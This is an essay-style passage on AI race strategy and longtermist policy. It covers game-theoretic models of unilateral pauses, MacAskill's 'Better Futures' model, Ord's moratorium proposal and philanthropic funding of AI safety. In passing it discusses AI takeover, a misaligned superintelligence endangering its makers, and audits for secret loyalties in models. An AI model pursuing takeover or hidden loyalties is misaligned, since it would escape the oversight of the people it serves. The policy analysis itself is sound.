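Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) describes it as a plan in which the safety-minded companies widen their lead, pause together when AI is about to become truly dangerous, work on making one system safe, and release it just before the others catch up. He says this amounts to the cruder plan of racing because "we are the good guys". Any company could believe that about itself, and if they all did, they would all race. He reminds Alexander of his old essay praising logical debate because it favours people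 who are right, while violence works equally well for everyone.

Alexander replied that his first choice is a mutual pause and his second is a pause among the safety-minded companies. If both fail, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's comparisons that nobody should ask Ukraine to lay down its arms, or a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace offers another analogy, in which Mexico's government learns that drug cartels are arming to overthrow it, and that a second militia plans to seize power first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government should reward the second militia or arrest it as well.

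Alexander's comparisons hold only if the careful company has a reasonable chance of aligning its AI. A nuclear weapon can protect its owner without being fired, but a misaligned superintelligence would endanger its makers as soon as they ran it. Pace's example depends on a government that can arrest both militias, whereas Alexander's argument is about what to do if no government will stop the race.

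### When does it pay to stop alone?

Game theory can show which assumptions matter most in this dispute. Carlsmith imagines two rival countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. When the other country is rushing, you have a reason to rush too. When it isn't, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and the benefits of getting there first may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

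The same reasoning applies to two equally matched companies, A and B. Suppose A scores 0 if everyone dies. If humanity survives, A scores 100 if it wins the race, 40 if B wins, and 70 if both go slowly and arrive together. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If both go slowly, the risk of extinction is 10%, so A scores 63 on average. The table shows A's average score for three levels of risk, assuming the danger is the same whoever wins.

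| Risk of extinction if anyone races | Both race | Only A races | Only B races | Both go slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56 | 80 | 32 | 63 |
| 50% | 35 | 50 | 20 | 63 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 5 | 2 | 63 |

At a 50% risk, stopping alone loses if B is certain to race, because A scores 20 instead of 35. But A might persuade B to follow. If the chance of that is *q*, stopping for good is worthwhile when

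**63q + 20(1 − q) > 35**

which means that *q* has to be above 35%. Irving's kind of pause needs much less. Suppose A stops for two months, then resumes if B hasn't followed, and the lost time cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 40%. A failed attempt then leaves A with 32 points, and the attempt is worthwhile if B has more than a 10% chance of following.

A conditional offer also gives B a better reason to agree. At a 20% risk, B would score 80 by racing after A had stopped for good, so it would race. If A is going to resume, refusing gives B only a 60% chance of winning and a score of about 61, slightly less than the 63 it would get by going slowly. A conditional offer can work when an unconditional stop would fail, provided that each company can check what the other is doing. Otherwise B could pretend to stop and race for the 80 points.

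If racing is 95% likely to kill everyone, A gives up almost nothing by stopping. Its score falls from 3.5 to 2 if B carries on and rises to 63 if B also stops, so even a 3% chance of persuading B makes stopping the better choice. This is close to MIRI's view of the race, and it explains why doomers give little weight to the argument that stopping would let someone worse win.

Stopping alone can be the better choice even when B is certain to race, if each company's AI would add its own danger. Suppose each company's superintelligence had a separate 50% chance of killing everyone. Humanity would have a 25% chance of surviving if both companies built one, and a 50% chance if only B did. A would score 17.5 by racing and 20 by stopping. But if A thought a victory for B was worth only 10 points instead of 40, perhaps because B answered to a dictator, A would score about 14 by racing and 5 by stopping.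 Two people can therefore agree about the risk of extinction and still disagree about stopping alone, because one is more worried about B winning.

All these results assume that B agrees about the risk. If B thinks racing carries only a 5% risk, it expects to score about 72 by refusing a conditional offer, which is more than the 70 it would get even from a tie with no risk. No offer of this kind will persuade B, so A would need better evidence of the danger or a law that binds them both.

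Altman and Musk responded favourably within days when Amodei called for a slower pace, so the chance that a rival would follow may well be above 10%. But they were agreeing to slow down, which is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than stopping. A leading company could learn more about whether rivals would stop by announcing a two-month pause, letting evaluators confirm it, and seeing what the others did.

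## What do longtermists want done about AI?

Toby Ord and William MacAskill both helped name longtermism, and both think AI could determine how the far future goes. Ord wants a moratorium on superintelligence. MacAskill has said he isn't sure whether AI development should currently go faster or slower, but leans slightly towards faster. They can disagree this much because longtermism sets a goal, a good long-run future, without specifying how to reach it. To choose a policy, a longtermist also has to judge when dangerous AI will arrive, whether governments could enforce a halt, and what people would do with the extra time.

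Some longtermists have deliberately not proposed a full programme. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) instead describe directions in which the prospect of superintelligence should shift almost anyone's policy, such as towards more safety work and less racing. They want civilisation to reach its full potential eventually, and preferably soon enough to benefit people now alive. People weigh these two aims differently depending on their values, and a strict longtermist gives nearly all the weight to the first.

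### Protection before danger

Bostrom proposed differential technological development in 2002. He expects scientists to invent most useful technologies sooner or later, so he thinks people have more influence over the order of inventions than over whether they happen. He therefore recommends speeding up technologies that protect against disaster and slowing down those that could cause one.

A longtermist can be an accelerationist about protective technologies, such as vaccines, and a decel about dangerous ones, such as engineered viruses, because the order in which they arrive matters. Suppose biologists will be able to build a deadly new virus in ten years and a vaccine against it in twelve, leaving the world unprotected for two years. If funders bring the vaccine forward by three years, the gap disappears. Making all research twice as fast would still leave a one-year gap, with the virus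 possible in year five and the vaccine in year six.

In AI, the protective work includes alignment research, computer security and tools for understanding what happens inside a model. MacAskill and Tom Davidson, who both work at the research group Forethought, extend the idea to theoretical subjects. In Forethought's July 2026 podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, they discuss directing AI researchers towards biodefence and interpretability, but also towards population ethics and the theory of collective decisions, work that might help philosophy keep up with engineering.

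Protective AI research is harder to separate from dangerous AI research than vaccines are from viruses. For example, training models with human feedback made them better behaved, but also made them good enough to sell to the public. People who fund safety research without considering what else it will make possible may speed up both kinds.

### Keeping the future open

Value lock-in happens when one set of values shapes the future permanently. An immortal AI-backed dictatorship would be an obvious case, but well-meaning people could also cause lock-in. If the great powers of 1700 had been able to make their values permanent, slavery might still be legal, and people in 2026 presumably have moral blind spots too.

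An AI that always obeys its owners would serve a dictator as readily as anyone else, but one that let nobody alter its values would preserve its designers' mistakes. MacAskill wants advanced AI to be corrigible (willing to accept correction) and to have good values that it can reflect on. Nobody yet knows how to give a superintelligence either property reliably.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord proposes to avoid lock-in through what he and MacAskill call the long reflection. Humanity would first reduce existential risk to a very low level. Then, while ordinary life carried on, it would take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future is worth having before making choices it couldn't undo, such as how to settle the galaxy.

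MacAskill has since described a similar aim that he calls viatopia, a state from which society can steer itself to a very good future without knowing in advance what that future looks like. According to Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), existential risk would probably be very low in a viatopia, many moral views could flourish, and people would make big decisions thoughtfully while many possible futures remained open.

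Both ideas require an authority that can stop, for example, a company from launching probes to claim distant stars before everyone else has finished thinking. An authority strong enough to do that for centuries could impose its own values. People would also consult AI systems while they reflected, and those systems could influence their conclusions. Postponing a few specific decisions, such as who owns the resources of space, would require much less power than postponing everything irreversible.

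### Surviving and flourishing

Most longtermist work on AI has aimed to prevent extinction or takeover. In August 2025 MacAskill began a series of essays, "Better Futures", arguing that improving the futures in which humanity survives is about as important. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, set out the argument as a simple model:

**expected value of the future = surviving × flourishing**

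Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe this century. Flourishing is how good the future will be if it does, as a share of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. MacAskill illustrates the model with an 80% chance of surviving and a future 10% as good as it could be. He describes these figures as close to his own views.

Suppose a donor can raise either survival or flourishing by one percentage point. Raising survival from 80% to 81% adds 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1% of the value of the best feasible future. Raising flourishing from 10% to 11% adds 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.8%, which is eight times as much. On these figures, eliminating the whole 20% risk would do as much good as raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5%.

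In general, a point of flourishing is worth as many points of survival as you get by dividing the first number by the second. The result varies a great deal with a person's outlook:

| Outlook | Surviving | Flourishing | Points of survival that one point of flourishing is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's illustration | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| Survival almost certain, future mostly wasted | 99% | 1% | 99 |
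| A free and prosperous world is nearly ideal | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| Catastrophe likely, future mostly wasted | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Catastrophe almost certain, future otherwise good | 5% | 50% | 0.1 |

The argument depends largely on the low figure for flourishing. MacAskill argues that the best feasible futures could be far better than a common-sense utopia, a society like ours with plenty of everything and without its worst faults. A figure near 10% can result if a future's value depends on several moral questions whose effects multiply. If society gets only half the possible value from its treatment of digital minds, half from its use of space and half from its choice of what lives to create, it ends up with 12.5% of the total. If the effects are averaged instead, it gets 50%, and a point of flourishing is worth only 1.6 points of survival. Nobody knows which calculation is right, and someone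 who thinks a free, prosperous world is close to the ideal will reject the low figure.

The comparison also assumes that a one-point gain in flourishing takes about as much effort as a one-point gain in survival. On MacAskill's figures, flourishing could take up to eight times as much effort and still be the better priority. He thinks there are concrete ways to improve flourishing today, but admits that progress on it is probably harder than progress on survival, and calls this the strongest argument against his view. Maxime Riche, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a blunter version of the objection, that long-run trajectories are so complex, and the evidence so thin, that trying to improve them is much less tractable than reducing existential risk. Extinction is also permanent, whereas a better constitution might last only a few generations. MacAskill's argument therefore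 depends on some early choices having permanent effects, which is one reason value lock-in matters so much to him.

He adds that a world that barely avoids catastrophe is probably badly coordinated, so the futures saved by preventing catastrophe may be worse than average. That seems plausible if the world escapes by luck. But governments that survived by recognising the danger and agreeing to stop might be unusually good at handling later problems.

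The line between reducing extinction risk and improving the future isn't fixed. During the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* in March 2025, effective altruists debated whether it was better to reduce the chance of extinction or to increase "the value of futures where we survive". MacAskill pointed out that most alignment work fell into the second category, because AI systems that killed everyone might still carry on a civilisation of their own. In his later model, however, an AI takeover that produced nothing of value counts as a failure to survive. The same grants could therefore place a funder in either camp, depending on the definition used.

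### What could go wrong with an aligned AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, look at what might threaten a good future if AI compressed a century of progress into a few years. They include AI takeover among their "grand challenges", but most of the others could arise even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked:

- **Power grabs.** A leader whose soldiers, police and civil servants are all AI systems no longer needs people who might refuse an order. Forethought's *Our research* includes proposals to audit models for secret loyalties, give several institutions access to the most capable systems and have governments buy AI from more than one supplier.
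- **Digital minds.** If some AI systems can suffer, companies could create and mistreat them in enormous numbers. Bostrom and his colleagues fear that countries with laws against this would lose business to countries without them. On Greaves and MacAskill's largest estimate of future lives, nearly everyone who ever lives would be digital.
- **Space.** Whoever first builds industry beyond Earth might claim most of the resources people will ever use. In November 2026, a podcast in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter discussed why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether America could then lock its rivals out.

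*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people can't always leave these problems to wiser AI advisers. Some decisions will have to be made before such advisers exist, and a dictator who already controls the army has no reason to take their advice. Countries are also more likely to agree to share the resources of space early, while each of them might still lose the race for those resources.

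These concerns can lead longtermists to favor different policies from doomers. Putting all advanced AI under one heavily guarded project would make it easier to monitor and stop, so the idea appeals to someone who fears only misaligned AI. But MacAskill worries that the people in charge of such a project could use it to take over.

### The doomers' reply

Doomers can answer that extinction would leave nobody to divide up the galaxy or protect digital minds. They can add that extinction is permanent, while survivors could later correct an unfair division of space. On MIRI's view, even power grabs are a secondary problem, because a would-be dictator who built a superintelligence would lose control of it and die with everyone else.

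Posting as wdmacaskill, MacAskill concedes that his comparison of scale holds only if existential risk is below 90%, and that the argument "gets a lot weaker the higher your p(doom)". MIRI's leaders put the risk higher than that if governments do nothing. At their level of risk, a gain in flourishing improves a future that will probably never happen, so a one-point gain in flourishing would have to be much easier to achieve than a one-point gain in the chance of survival to be worth pursuing.

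MacAskill puts existential risk from AI at roughly 1–10%, depending on the definition. At those odds the doomers' reply is much weaker, because humanity will probably survive and then have to live with whatever arrangements it has made. The claim that survivors can fix their mistakes later also fails if lock-in happens during the same few years as the danger from AI. The two sides mostly disagree here about the probability of catastrophe, and a longtermist who accepted MIRI's forecast would have good reason to set "Better Futures" aside.

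### Ord's moratorium and MacAskill's month

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord gives 2038 as his median date for AI capable of taking over the world, with an 80% range from about three years to over a hundred years away. He still wants a moratorium now, which he prefers to a pause because development resumes by default after a pause, whereas a moratorium stays in place until society finds a compelling case for lifting it. He hasn't decided where to draw the line, but suggests a ceiling on capability, a limit on yearly gains or a cap on the computing power that companies use to automate AI research.

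Ord thinks building superintelligence would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it. He also expects verification to be easier than sceptics assume. He cites the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union showed each other that they had destroyed nuclear bombers by sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces on the runway for the other side's spy planes to see. Rivals could similarly show that they had destroyed matching numbers of chips. Ord also hopes that AI researchers will come to see some work as shameful, much as most biologists don't want to try cloning people even though they could.

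He acknowledges that a moratorium could backfire if chips piled up, or if many developers waited just below the limit, ready to race when the moratorium ended. But he thinks it might become normal, discourage speculative investment and get easier to maintain each year.

MacAskill's slight preference for speed comes from the same worry about accumulated chips. If AI automates its own research sooner, computing power will be scarcer at that point, so the resulting explosion should be slower and smaller. The public would also see the danger earlier. He says he keeps changing his mind on the question and that it matters less than how people govern the explosion. He definitely wants society to have the option of slowing down later. His argument depends on chips remaining a bottleneck, and it does little to address the concern that researchers need many more years to solve alignment.

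He also fears that campaigning for a decades-long ban puts off potential allies. He describes trying to persuade a donor who took AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The donor assumed that "AI safety" meant stopping AI, considered that hopeless, and was annoyed to hear about it.

In January 2026 Forethought published MacAskill's sketch of a much shorter pause. Experts would use benchmarks to help judge when an intelligence explosion was about to begin. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month at that point and hold a convention on AI limits, space resources, the rights of digital beings and the protection of democracy. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. America's estimated lead of several months over its closest rival is long enough for a one-month pause. MacAskill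 says a month is politically feasible and that delegates could extend the pause, but he doesn't currently plan to develop the proposal.

A month is very little time to write several treaties, so most of the drafting would have to happen beforehand. Another difficulty, raised by one reader, is that experts might declare an explosion that wasn't happening, or wait for one that never came while gradual dangers built up.

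Even longtermists who favour a long halt have a reason to insist that it end. A commenter on *Deconfusing Pauses* thought a halt could be valuable for years or decades, but only if people eventually lifted it. On the extreme view that a future without superintelligence is worth nothing by comparison, a halt that raises the chance of surviving AI from 80% to 90% is worthwhile only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 11%. If the halt raises survival from 10% to 50%, as a doomer might expect, that chance need only be below 80%. Someone who thinks humanity could have a splendid future without superintelligence can accept a higher chance of permanence in either case.

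The wider effective altruism movement is divided too. *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (2025) found that about 26% of forum members who voted thought it wrong to invest in AI, but only about 7% thought it wrong to use AI at all. The median voter seemed to accept safety work inside AI companies. Voters were self-selected, so these figures represent the forum's keener debaters better than longtermists.

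### What the money pays for

Grants show which longtermist ideas have won support. The largest funder with roots in this movement is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes that the organisation funds a range of approaches and has no "single theory of change" for making AI go well.

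Berger gave a recognisably longtermist reason for funding this work before it was popular. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), he said his colleagues had seen "a low probability, but a really big outcome". He thinks philanthropists should build safeguards because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. In November 2025, Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation at OpenAI.

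Campaigners for a pause have far less money than technical safety researchers. *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, an appeal from a PauseAI organiser, gives a projected annual budget of $440,000 for a staff of three. Coefficient's technical safety grants in 2025 came to more than 350 times that. A research field costs more than a small campaign, but the difference suggests that longtermist money has done much more to speed up safety research than to slow the development of dangerous AI.

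"Better Futures" has had a modest effect on grants so far. In 2026 EA Funds announced that a Transformative AI Fund would replace its Long-Term Future Fund, which had given out almost $35 million since 2017. The new fund will mainly support technical safety and governance, including governance after AGI. It may also support work on flourishing futures and digital sentience, but EA Funds expects this to be a small minority of its grants. It will fund work on pandemics and nuclear weapons only where they involve AI, although both could also end civilisation.

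### Give now or wait?

Smith cites an estimate that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could soon create $370 billion in new charitable assets, enough for roughly $40 billion a year in grants. MacAskill and Davidson argue that large donors should keep most of their money until the intelligence explosion is under way. These donors would save because they expect dangerous AI soon, unlike a longtermist who saves because she expects it in 2088. Their investments in AI might grow 10 to 100 times, and they could then use millions of AI systems as researchers instead of competing to hire a few hundred people.

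*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, by the grantmaking charity Manifund, says MacAskill's draft suggested that a large donor might give about 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund recommends 30–50%. It points out that other donors also own AI shares. In its example, a donor who gives $1 billion now supplies half of the field's funding. If the donor waits until that $1 billion has grown to $10 billion, everyone else's money has also multiplied, and the donor supplies about 1% of a trillion dollars a year. Waiting would do more good only if each percentage point of the field's funding achieved more than 50 times as much then as it does now.

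AI labour might be productive enough to meet that threshold, but Manifund's second objection fits the doomers' fears better. A donor who waits until AI can run a foundation before giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment may find that people are no longer in control. New organisations also need years to find good staff and earn trust.

MacAskill still wants donors to give some money now. He thinks there are good opportunities for perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and he especially favours grants that make it possible to spend well later. He and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill also worries that the argument for waiting might fail if philanthropists can learn to spend huge sums well only through trial and error, because more AI labour would not shorten that process.
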